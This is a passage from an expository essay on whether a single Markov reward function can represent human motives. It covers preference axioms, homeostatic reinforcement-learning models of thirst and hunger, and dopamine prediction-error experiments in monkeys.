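with 0 for everything else. Abel and colleagues use the mirror image of this case, in which the agent must choose a different action in each of two states, and Bowling and colleagues report that a later paper from the same group repairs it by constructing a larger state. So a motive that no reward function could express over one set of states needs only a single extra yes-or-no fact.

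### Five conditions on a person's preferences

Bowling and colleagues examine when the reward hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. They prove that a Markov reward function, with a discount factor γ that may vary from step to step, can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Each axiom excludes some recognisable human motives. Four come from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, and the fifth is new.

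*Completeness* requires that, for any two histories, a person prefers one or is indifferent. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* objects that some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable. This differs from indifference: someone who is indifferent between two office jobs will take whichever pays £100 more, but someone torn between becoming a musician and becoming a doctor will probably still be torn after a £100 pay rise. A reward function cannot represent being torn in this way, because it assigns each history a total, and any two totals are either equal or one is larger.

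*Transitivity* rules out preferences that form a circle. Suppose a job hunter chooses the higher salary unless the difference is £2,000 or less, in which case they choose the more interesting work. Job X pays £30,000 and is fascinating, Y pays £32,000 and is fairly interesting, and Z pays £34,000 and is dull. The job hunter prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but also prefers Z to X, because Z pays £4,000 more. No assignment of numbers can rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X.

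*Independence* requires that a person who prefers one option to another still prefers it when both carry the same chance of being replaced by the same third outcome. A sense of fairness can conflict with this. If a parent has one bicycle for two children and doesn't mind which child gets it, independence implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to either child, but many parents would much rather toss the coin.

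*Continuity* requires that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. For the person keeping a fast, suppose A is a comfortable day of fasting, B is an uncomfortable one, and C is a day on which they break the fast. The axiom then implies that the person would accept some risk of breaking the fast in return for comfort. If no amount of comfort outweighs the duty to fast, they would accept no such risk, and their preferences violate continuity.

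In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) formalise such cases with an axiom they call "Safety First", which describes an outcome so bad that a gamble with any chance of it is worse than every gamble without. They show that representing these preferences takes two numbers compared lexicographically, meaning that the second matters only when options tie on the first. Melvin Hausner had proved in the 1950s that dropping continuity and keeping the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms leads to lists of numbers compared in this way. For the fast, the first number would be the probability of keeping it and the second would be comfort.

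This motive is more extreme than it sounds. Nearly everything a person does, including walking home past a café, slightly changes the chance that they will break the fast, so comfort would almost never influence the decision. A single reward number with a large penalty for breaking the fast may describe most conscientious people better. If a day's comfort is worth at most 10 and breaking the fast is worth −1,000, the agent never breaks it for comfort, but will accept up to about a 1% risk of breaking it in exchange for a full day's comfort. So we can't conclude that a person's preferences violate continuity just because they say nothing would make them break a duty.

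*Temporal γ-indifference*, the new axiom, limits how an event can change preferences about what comes after it. If t·A means that event t happens and A follows, the axiom amounts to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where u is the utility of a history and γ(t) is between 0 and 1. An event can weaken or remove the person's preference between A and B, but it can't reverse or strengthen it. The parent's preferences violate this, because giving the first child a bicycle makes a bicycle better than books for the second, and giving books does the opposite. Keeping a promise, taking revenge and wanting a change from yesterday's dinner can all violate it in the same way.

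Events such as the birth of a child can also make people care more about the future. Bowling and colleagues show that this can be represented by letting γ(t) exceed 1. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* similarly concludes that rational preferences may require both a reward and a second signal that multiplies later rewards.

Even when a reward function meets all five conditions, its individual numbers mean little by themselves. Abel and Ho compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences to its meaning, so two functions with different numbers mean the same thing if they produce the same ranking. For instance, doubling every reward leaves the person's preferences unchanged.

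### Several goals, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate consider three classes of goal and ask when a single Markov reward function can rank all policies, including the bad ones, in the order the goal requires. Their standard is strict because the states, actions and discount factor must stay the same.

They begin with agents that have several objectives. Suppose that someone cares about both work and family, and that J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals for each under a given policy. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single reward function reproduces the person's ranking, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does, which gives each policy the value

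w₁J₁ + w₂J₂.

The theorem excludes a person who judges their life by whichever side is doing worse. Suppose all work scores (10, 0), all family scores (0, 10), and choosing between them at random each day scores (5, 5). This person thinks the mixture is best, because its worse score is 5 rather than 0. But a weighted sum puts the mixture halfway between the other two, so it can never rank above both. The theorem also excludes people who count how many of their goals reach a minimum standard, and people who want to earn as much as possible provided they see enough of their children.

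Bowling and colleagues find that constraints like the last one can violate both independence and continuity. They conclude that such constraints don't always fit their notion of "goals and purposes". This defence is weak for human motivation, because earning money subject to seeing one's children is a purpose in the ordinary sense. A better reply is that few people treat the constraint as absolute. Most would miss one bedtime for a large enough sum, and a single reward function can represent a steep trade-off.

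A risk-averse person might take $900,000 for certain over an even chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble is worth $1,000,000 on average. Economists usually explain this with a utility function that rises more slowly as the total grows. Skalse and Abate prove that changing the rewards in a Markov reward function generally can't reproduce this slowing. If a new function ranks all conceivable trajectories in the same order as the old one, its totals are the old totals multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Their proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, and they point out exceptions when only some trajectories are possible.

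It is easy to see why with two prizes, one possibly arriving today and the other tomorrow. Let the utility of winning zero, one or two prizes be 0, 1 and 1.4. Tomorrow's prize is then worth 1 to someone who won nothing today, but 0.4 to someone who has already won. A Markov reward function must assign it the same number in both cases unless the state includes earlier winnings. If it does, the reward can be

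r = U(new total) − U(old total),

and, ignoring discounting, these differences add up to the utility of the final total. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) studies agents whose state includes a running total of this kind, which it calls a stock. Abel and Ho mention that a stock also allows for goals such as keeping a total within a certain range.

However, a running total doesn't account for every attitude to risk. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* cites the Allais paradox. In its usual form, people choose between £1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of £1 million and a 10% chance of £5 million, and many of the same people choose the chance of £5 million. Both options in the first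 choice include an 89% chance of £1 million, and the second choice only replaces this with an 89% chance of nothing. Independence requires that a part shared by both options not affect which one people prefer. Adding wealth to the state doesn't help, because the person is equally rich before each choice. The modeller would have to count the disappointment of losing a near-certain million as part of the outcome, and so record the odds that the person turned down.

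The remaining class is what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is an instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting state. A human equivalent is someone who enjoys living on an island as long as there is a ferry, even though they never take it. In any particular environment, the modeller can list the states from which the person could leave and reward only those. If the ferry company closes, the list is out of date, and the same reward function rewards being trapped. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward function works for every possible set of transitions, unless the modal part of the task makes no difference to the ranking. Similarly, Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but none that works in all of them.

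The modeller can add "the ferry is running" to the state, but this covers only one way of losing the option to leave, and there may be others the modeller hasn't thought of. It probably also matters to the islander whether they believe they can leave, which is a fact about the person.

### Whether one number is enough

These results bear on a dispute that began with *Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton. The paper proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward, whereas the reward hypothesis is about goals. It also argued that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk, so researchers should prefer it to more specialised methods. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that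 agents with several separate rewards would be a better basis for general intelligence, partly because of biological evidence and partly because a single reward can encourage unsafe behaviour.

Skalse and Abate's theorems support each side on different points. Silver and his co-authors are right about weighted combinations, which are exactly what one reward function can express. They are right about risk only if the state includes what the agent has already gained, and even then they are wrong about the choices in the Allais paradox. The theorems don't refute their main claim, because an agent that maximises one number might still develop every ability we associate with intelligence. The two lines of work are not entirely opposed, since two of Silver's co-authors, Precup and Singh, also worked with Abel on the paper that proved the first impossibility results.

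*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts Bowling and colleagues' theorem but questions how far it applies to living things. It separates the goal evolution serves across generations from the goals an organism pursues within its lifetime, such as regulating its temperature and water balance. It argues that the reward hypothesis has different problems at each level.

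### What a larger state repairs, and what it costs

Adding variables to the state repairs failures that come from forgetting. Matching presents, kept promises, revenge, variety and a declining appetite for prizes all become ordinary Markov rewards once the state includes the relevant part of the past. Bowling and colleagues show that this always works if the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The reward for event t after history h is then

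r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

which is how much the event adds to the utility of everything so far. The risk-averse prizewinner is a special case in which the only relevant part of the history is the total.

Adding detail to the state doesn't make incomparable values comparable, because it only gives the person more histories that they can't compare. It also doesn't let a reward function express an absolute duty, although a large enough penalty can approximate one. Nor does it capture a concern for chances themselves. If the state includes running totals for work and family, the reward can depend on which actually did worse, but a parent who wants each child to have an equal chance of getting the bicycle cares about the toss itself, whoever wins. The modeller could record whether there was a fair toss and reward that. Similarly, a reward function can represent the job hunter's circular preferences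 if the modeller treats "job X when Y was available" and "job X when Z was available" as different outcomes.

Some motives require many more states than others. Matching two presents requires adding one yes-or-no fact to the state, but k such facts multiply the number of states by 2ᵏ, and a complete record of thirty yes-or-no choices has more than a billion possible versions. If the state includes the whole history, the agent is never in the same state twice, so it can't learn a state's value by returning to it. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent with limited memory might be unable to compute such a reward.

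Researchers sometimes limit the added complexity by using a reward machine, which stores only the parts of the past that affect the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of an agent that has to collect ore and take it to a market, where it earns a reward of 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. The machine has to store which metal the agent is carrying and its progress through the task, but not the route it took. Ordinary reward machines can produce only fixed rewards, so the paper extends them to rewards that vary randomly.

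The loss of testability is more serious for a theory of human motivation. If the state includes the whole history, a person is never in the same state twice, so even behaviour that looks inconsistent is a deterministic policy, and the trivial reward function fits it perfectly. Redescribing outcomes makes the axioms untestable too, since no behaviour can violate transitivity or independence if a modeller can relabel every outcome after the event. To avoid this, a modeller can choose the variables in advance and measure them separately from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Hydration can be measured separately with a blood test, but "whatever made her leave the glass" can only be inferred from the fact that she left it.

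### What behaviour leaves open

Even if a suitable reward function exists, we may not be able to work out which one a person has. Experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people often break the axioms of rational choice. Bowling and colleagues reply that goals are distinct from the behaviour used to pursue them, so a person may have perfectly rational goals and pursue them badly. That is possible, but it means that no behaviour can count decisively against any reward function, since we can always say that the person pursued the goal badly.

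Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this formally. They study machines that infer what people want by watching them. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. With no restrictions on the planner, every reward function can be made to fit any policy, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward function.

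Someone who drinks when thirsty might want to drink and be good at getting what they want, might want to stay thirsty and reliably do the opposite of what they want, or might want nothing and drink mechanically. All three would produce the same behaviour in every state, so watching the person in more situations doesn't help tell them apart. Choosing the wrong explanation could also lead to a large loss. For any policy a helper adopts on the person's behalf, some reward function compatible with the behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible.

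Choosing the simplest pair of planner p and reward function R that fits a person's policy π is not enough to identify the person's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Applying p to R gives π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. But a few extra lines of code turn the policy into a trivial pair, in which the reward function gives 1 for whatever the person does and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This pair is therefore among the simplest that fit. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a plausible pair from its opposite, (−p, −R), because reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a couple of minus signs to the program.

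They also argue that the explanation we would accept is considerably more complex than the trivial one. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to specify the size of each such bias. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The proofs about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since a language could be designed to give the true pair of planner and reward function a one-character name.

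In practice, people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we must share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which motives are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They also infer that we can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. One such assumption might be that a person who gulps down water after a long walk wanted it.

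Their results concern behaviour, so evidence from inside the body might still rule some pairs out. If a researcher found a brain signal that rose whenever a thirsty person drank, that would be a reason to doubt that the person secretly wanted to stay thirsty. But the researcher would first have to assume that the signal stood for reward rather than punishment.

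## Computer simulations that put the body inside the environment

Several groups have simulated agents with simple bodies, described by variables such as hydration that researchers can measure separately from behaviour. They treat the body as part of the environment and use an ordinary learning algorithm to train the agent to look after its body.

### Reward as a fall in drive

In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that deficits such as hunger and thirst create drives, and that anything that reduces a drive is rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) turned this idea into a reward function in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They tied reward to the body's stability, which researchers can observe, because the claim that animals seek reward is circular if reward is defined as whatever animals seek.

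The model describes the body as a list of variables, H = (h₁, …, h_N), such as blood sugar and temperature. Each has a set point, hᵢ*, which is its ideal level. The drive is the body's distance from its set points,

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where n and m determine how steeply drive grows with the deficit. If an outcome changes the body by K, the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K).

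Take water as the only variable, with a set point of 10, and let D(h) = (10 − h)². A glass adds 3 units. If the walker comes in with h = 4, the first glass lowers the drive from 36 to 9 and earns 27. At h = 9, the same glass takes the level to 12, which raises the drive from 1 to 4 and earns −3. The reward function is the same both times. For a drink of k units below or above the set point, it is

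r(h, k) = 2k(10 − h) − k²,

so a three-unit glass changes from a reward to a punishment at h = 8.5. The risk-averse prizewinner's reward had the same form, since it was the change in the utility of a running total. Here the total is the water in the body and its utility is −D.

Without the k² term, the reward would be proportional to thirst multiplied by the amount of water, much like Bindra's formula. The reward for the drink at h = 9 would then be 6, and a bucket would be more rewarding than a glass. Keramati and Gutkin propose testing their prediction that the value of a drink rises with its size and then falls once the drink overshoots the set point.

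Other choices of n and m make needs interact. With n = 4 and m = 2, a meal that removes a hunger of 2 gives a reward of 4 to someone who isn't thirsty. If the person is also 6 units short of water, the same meal lowers the total drive only from about 36.2 to 36, giving a reward of about 0.2. This matches the observation that one severe need can suppress interest in others. All the needs also trade off on a single scale, as the reward hypothesis requires.

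### Why this agent has to discount

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent with this reward looks after its body as well as possible, provided that it discounts the future. Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive after one step, and so on. The return is

G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each later drive appears twice, once as the end of one step and once as the start of the next. Collecting the terms gives

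G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

Because the agent can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive when γ is below 1, the plan with the largest return has the smallest discounted sum of later drives. The proof covers paths that end at the set point, where the last drive is zero. It also extends to endless paths if the drive stays bounded, because the leftover term goes to zero.

Three plans for the thirsty walker, all ending at the set point, illustrate the result:

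| Plan | Drive at each step | Return, γ = 0.9 | Return, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink three units, then three more | 36, 9, 0 | 35.1 | 36 |
| Wait, then drink six units | 36, 36, 0 | 32.4 | 36 |
| Walk on in the heat, then drink ten units | 36, 100, 0 | 26 | 36 |

Without discounting, nearly dying of thirst before drinking is as good as drinking straight away, because the reward for the later relief exactly cancels the punishment for getting thirstier. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount to stay stable, which would explain why they do. But the need for discounting comes from defining reward as a fall in drive. If the critic instead punished the agent at each step by an amount equal to its current drive, the undiscounted totals would be −9, −36 and −100, and the agent would choose correctly. The proof therefore explains discounting only if brains compute reward as a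 fall in drive.

### Taste, anticipation and overeating

Swallowed water takes time to reach the blood, so a reward based on the change in the body would arrive too late to reinforce the right action. In the model, the critic instead calculates the reward from an estimate of the drink's effect, based on its taste and feel, while the body changes by the true amount. If half of a three-unit drink goes directly into the stomach through a tube, a walker at h = 4 senses only 1.5 units and receives a reward of 15.75, although its drive falls by 27.

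Keramati and Gutkin used this estimate to reproduce an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for water delivered to the stomach. The estimate also complicates the boundary of the agent, as Byrnes's spider did. If an animal has to learn how much good a taste predicts, its primary reward depends partly on something learned.

The model also covers actions that seem to make the body's state worse. When researchers repeatedly gave rats a cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, the fall in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats became warmer than normal. Hull's theory does not easily explain this, because a rat that warms itself before the injection is moving away from its set point. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent could either warm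 up in response to the cue or do nothing, and it learned to warm up because this reduced the discounted total of later deviations from the set point. In Barto's terms, the agent was acting on its internal environment.

Another simulation examined how an animal could learn to avoid fatal states without entering them. The researchers started 100,000 agents 30 units from the set point and let each move one unit up or down on every trial. Over 1,500 trials, none strayed more than 61 units, because each step away brought a punishment that made another step away less likely. However, these agents could always move back toward the set point, which a person lost in a desert can't do.

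Drive reduction does not explain why people eat pudding when they are full. For very palatable foods, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, to the reward. Agents with access to such food settled above their set point and ate more in total. With the squared drive, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). Suppose the glass contains lemonade with a bonus of 6. At h = 9 the reward is −3 + 6 = 3, the same as for plain water if the set point were 11, or if the body sensed a level of 9 as 8. The person might like the taste, need more water than we thought, or misjudge their thirst, and for this drink all three explanations imply the same reward at every level of hydration. Varying the water content would help distinguish a taste bonus from a real change of set point, which wouldn't depend on the size of the drink.

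Adding the bonus also means accepting that some reward is unrelated to need. Keramati and Gutkin restrict their theory to rewards that have a corresponding regulatory system, and name social rewards and novelty as problems for future work.

### A search for the best reward function

One way to find out where a reward for novelty might come from is to let something like evolution choose the reward function. Singh and colleagues separate reward from fitness, which stands for reproductive success. An agent never receives its fitness. It learns from a reward function r over its lifetime, and the researchers then score the history it produced. The optimal reward function is

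r* = the r that maximises the average of F(history of an agent that learns from r),

where F is the fitness measure and the average runs over many environments. The obvious candidate is to reward the agent for exactly what fitness counts. The researchers wanted to know whether anything does better.

Their first experiment used a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms, with boxes in two of the four corners. The agent could move, open a box or eat. Food was available for one step after a box opened, and then it escaped. An open box closed again with a probability of 0.1 per step, and a closed box contained food. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and the state of the two boxes. In one condition the agent lived for 10,000 steps with food throughout. In the other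 it lived for 20,000 steps, with no food in the first half.

The best reward functions favored opening boxes as well as eating. When there was food throughout, the best one gave a reward of up to 0.7 for having eaten, but it also gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for having just opened a box. When food appeared only in the second half of the agent's life, the best one usually gave a hungry agent −0.05 per step, but only −0.01 just after it opened a box. An agent with this reward function spent the first half of its life playing with the boxes, and when food appeared it already knew where to go. An agent rewarded only for eating had no reason to open anything until then, and later tended to wait beside one box while the better agent ran between the two. Some reward functions encouraged opening boxes so strongly that the agent neglected to eat.

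The second experiment had a bird look for worms in three dead-end corridors. After the bird ate a worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the bird couldn't see it without going there. The reward was a weighted sum of being fed and of novelty,

r = β_F × (1 if fed, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Averaged over 200 environments, a bird rewarded only for eating ate about 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward function had weights of 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty, and with it the bird ate 408.7.

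The bird rewarded only for food did badly because its planning assumed that what it could see was the whole state, so it expected food where it had found some before and got stuck. The novelty reward compensated for this defect. Since c depends on the bird's past, the state has to include it, and the internal environment can keep the count.

Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic motivation (doing something for its own sake) and extrinsic motivation differ only in degree. Eating contributes to reproductive success fairly directly and childhood play contributes by a long and uncertain route, but evolution can make either a primary reward, even though neither is reproductive success itself. The experiments are good evidence that rewarding fitness directly can reduce fitness when the learner has a short life or a faulty model of the world. They are weaker evidence that the two kinds of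 motivation differ only in degree, because the foraging reward has distinct terms for novelty and food, which could easily be labelled intrinsic and extrinsic. The difference in degree is in how directly each activity leads to offspring, not in the form of the reward function. The researchers also supplied the novelty term themselves because they expected it to help, so the search only determined how much weight to give it.

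### Agents with several needs

A person's needs change much faster than their habits, so an agent that had to relearn its values whenever it became hungry would adapt too slowly. In *Neural Networks With Motivation*, Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2021) give a neural network its current needs as an input alongside its location. They write the needs as a vector μ and multiply each physical reward by the corresponding need. Rats normally dislike very salty food but seek it out when they lack sodium. The model represents this switch as a change in μ from −1 to +1. The network learns values Q(s, a, μ) for combinations of state, action and need, so when the needs change, it behaves differently without any change to its connections. The researchers call μ motivation, but it enters the equations just as Barto's internal state does.

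The researchers also tested the network in another grid of four rooms, one each for water, food, sleep and play. Entering a room earned a reward equal to the agent's current need for what the room supplied, and reset that need to zero. The other needs grew by 1 per step up to a limit, θ. An agent that stays in one room averages a reward of 0.5 per step, and one that alternates between two rooms averages 1. An agent that tours all four rooms, spending three steps in each, averages 10/3 if θ is high enough. The researchers trained the network at 41 values of θ. It learned the tour when θ was high and alternated between two rooms when θ was low. When θ was between about 1.7 and 3, it alternated but stayed an extra step in one room.

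The tour is worthwhile because nine steps away from water raise the reward for the next drink to 9, and the growing thirst carries no penalty in the meantime. In a homeostatic version, the same thirst would subtract 1 per step, and the drink would only restore what was lost. The two models therefore have opposite implications for whether an agent should work up a thirst before a drink. Some people go for a walk to enjoy their dinner more, but it would take an experiment to tell whether they like the sharper hunger or the walk itself.

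*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* explicitly counts the dynamics within the body as part of the environment. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews the field and suggests how homeostatic reinforcement learning might apply to human motivation beyond physiological needs. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), the reward is again proportional to the fall in drive, and in one condition an agent can observe its partner's internal state as well as its own. If the agent's drive depends only on its own hunger, seeing the partner's hunger gives it a reason to help only when helping eventually benefits the agent. For the partner's hunger to matter in itself, the modeller has to let it affect the agent's drive.

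Engineers have borrowed the idea for drones and other robots. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "internal environment" that contains the battery level and the mission time. As either moves away from its proper range, a "motivational gate" adds a penalty to the reward, which pushes the robot towards routes that use less power or time. Shuvaev's group multiplied the reward by the need, but Shan, Guidi and colleagues add a penalty instead because a bounded addition keeps the prediction errors stable. In their simulations, the whole system learned faster and more safely than standard methods. It also included cue-based learning and planning, so the improvement can't be attributed to the gate alone.

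### Maximising or returning to balance

Klopf (1972), in *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, argued that animals are heterostats, systems that seek a maximum, rather than homeostatic agents, which try to return to a fixed condition. He thought animals maximise the excitation of their nerve cells minus the inhibition, which he identified with pleasure minus pain. He kept homeostasis as a subgoal, necessary but not sufficient for reaching the maximum. In his theory, each neuron is also a heterostat. If firing brings it more excitation within about a second, it strengthens the excitatory connections that made it fire, and if firing brings inhibition, it strengthens the inhibitory connections that were active. Klopf reached this theory through an analogy between neurons and people, and admitted that his reasoning was not rigorous.

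Barto, whom Klopf influenced, compares seeking equilibrium to looking for a particular web site. The search ends when the person finds the site, just as seeking equilibrium ends when the gap between the actual and desired states is zero. He compares reinforcement learning to looking for the best-tasting wine, which in principle requires trying every wine. He thinks machines need to keep searching in this way if they are to keep developing.

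In Keramati and Gutkin's model, though, the agent both maximises its return, like any other reinforcement learner, and seeks balance, because the maximum is at the set point. From h = 4 no plan can earn more than 36, because the return is 36 minus a quantity that is never negative. The agent's search also isn't much like looking for a known web site, because only the critic has the set point and the learner has to discover by trial what raises its reward. Barto himself accepts that drive reduction can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. So to tell whether an organism that maximises reward also seeks balance, we need to know whether its reward function has a highest point that the organism can reach and then has no reason to leave.

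Thirst can probably be modelled as a drive to correct a bodily deficit, but curiosity is harder to fit, and adding a drive for exploration to Hull's list doesn't obviously help. The psychologist Robert White objected in 1959 that exploration meets no bodily deficit, and that animals often seek out novelty, which seems to increase a drive rather than reduce it. A 1950s experiment by William Dember and his colleagues suggests a compromise. They put rats in a figure-of-eight runway with different stripes on each loop, so that a moving rat had a nearly constant view on one loop and a changing view on the other. Rats that first preferred the constant view later spent most of their time with the changing one, and few switched the other way. Dember and Earl proposed that animals prefer slightly more complexity than they are used to, and that the preferred level rises as they get used to it.

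In homeostatic terms, this is a set point that moves away as the animal approaches it. An agent with such a set point always seeks balance and never reaches it, so to an observer it would look like one of Klopf's maximisers. The same could be true of a person who wants a slightly larger salary after every rise. A reward function can represent this if the state includes the moving set point and the modeller specifies in advance how it moves.

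### Whether brains work this way

Each of these simulations shows that certain assumptions are enough to produce a behaviour. A fixed reward function that takes the body as an input can make an agent stop drinking when sated, prepare for cold or overeat, even if thirst is not placed inside the agent. But other assumptions might produce the same behaviour, and a single model already allows three explanations of the lemonade. Some physiologists also think that the body stores no set point for weight, which stays steady because opposing processes balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that any such balance can be described by an energy function whose lowest point acts as a set point. This defends the mathematics, but it also means that a good fit does not show that the brain stores a target.

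Predictions that differ between models are more informative. Suppose an animal presses a lever for 1 gram of food, and after an hour each press delivers only 0.125 grams. In older feedback models, the animal responds whenever its level drops below the set point, so it should change directly from a slow, steady rate of pressing to a faster one. Keramati and Gutkin's agent still expects a full gram at its first press after the change. The smaller amount leaves it well short of the set point, so it presses in a quick burst before settling down.

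Their equations also do not specify which cells would calculate drive or reward. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends the theory to how the brain might adjust learned values to the state of the body. Shuvaev's group compared their network with recordings from the mouse ventral pallidum, a brain region involved in motivation. Like the recordings, the trained network contained two populations of units with opposite responses to reward and punishment. This similarity is better evidence than matching behaviour, but a different network trained on the same task might develop similar units. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to dopamine, whose response to the taste of salt depends on whether the animal needs sodium.

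## Brain experiments: whether dopamine is the reward

People who ask whether a brain chemical could be the reward usually mean dopamine. Nearly all the cells that release it are in two neighbouring regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. If dopamine carried the reward signal, these cells would respond as strongly to a familiar drink as to a surprising one. Researchers have been testing this prediction for about four decades.

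### Recordings from monkeys

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) draws on more than a decade of recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey learned to touch a lever when a small light came on, and received a drop of fruit juice. Before training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its usual rate when the juice should have come. This was more than a second after the light, with nothing in between to mark the time. Juice that came half a second earlier or later than usual set off a burst again.

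Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways. Their responses to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice were similar, but a puff of air on the hand or salty water in the mouth did not set off the same bursts.

The prediction error has the same pattern. Suppose that water is worth 1 to a thirsty monkey, and leave out discounting, so that

δ = R + V(next state) − V(previous state).

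No further reward is due after the water, so the next state is worth 0. Before training the monkey expects nothing, and after training it expects 1 once the light is on. When the water is due, the errors are:

- unexpected water: 1 + 0 − 0 = 1
- the same water, fully predicted: 1 + 0 − 1 = 0
- predicted water that never comes: 0 + 0 − 1 = −1

For a trained monkey, the light comes without warning and raises the expected reward from 0 to 1, so it produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1.

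The match is less exact during training. If each error closes half the gap, the error at the water is 1, 0.5 and 0.25 over the first three trials, while the error at the light is 0, 0.5 and 0.75, so one rises exactly as fast as the other falls. In experiments, however, the response to the light grows faster than the response to the juice fades, as Byrnes points out in *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, a post he has since revised.

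With the same water and the same thirst, the error is 1 if the monkey doesn't expect the drink and 0 if it does. No reward function over environment states can produce both errors, even if the environment includes thirst, because the difference comes from V, the learner's own estimate. A modeller could add V to the state, but that would move the agent's boundary and make everything the agent has learned part of the environment.

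It is harder to tell reward from error by watching what an animal pursues. As long as the agent's expectations stay fixed, the later values cancel out and the discounted errors add up to

δ₁ + γδ₂ + γ²δ₃ + … = G − V(S₀),

where G is the return and S₀ is the starting state. The agent can't change V(S₀), so the plan with the largest total error is also the plan with the largest return. An animal that behaved as if it wanted more dopamine could therefore be maximising either. The two come apart once expectations can change, because an agent that maximised its errors would benefit from expecting too little.

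Animal learning theory offers stricter tests. In blocking, an animal first learns that stimulus A predicts juice. The experimenter then adds a new stimulus to A and gives the same juice. The new stimulus comes before juice just as reliably as A does, but the animal learns little about it because it already expects the juice. Waelti (2001) used this procedure while recording from dopamine neurons. According to the summary in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, the neurons didn't react when no juice followed the blocked stimulus, but they fired when juice did follow it. They also passed a test with a stimulus that predicted no reward. After this stimulus, a missing reward caused no dip in firing, and an unexpected reward caused a strong burst.

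### The reward that feeds the error

Schultz and colleagues keep the reward separate from the dopamine signal. To compute a prediction error, a brain needs a measure of reward, a measure of how the prediction has just changed, a place to add the two, and a way to send the result to the areas that make predictions. They propose that dopamine neurons add the two measures. On this account, the reward is an input to these neurons and could still be a function of the environment in Barto's sense, with the body included. They also observe that animals value the same stimulus differently depending on their internal state.

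This input seems to depend on how much the juice is worth to the animal, not just on its volume. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* describes recordings from 83 neurons in monkeys trained on three cues. Each cue meant an equal chance of two amounts of juice: 0.1 or 0.4 ml, 0.5 or 0.8 ml, or 0.9 or 1.2 ml. The larger amount was always 0.15 ml above the average for its cue, so an error measured in millilitres would have been the same for all three. The neurons' responses instead followed marginal utility, the worth of an extra drop to the animal, as estimated from its choices. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013) likewise concludes that the signal reflects subjective value. A Markov reward function can represent this without a running total of juice, because the utility curve applies to each drink separately.

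### Switching the neurons on

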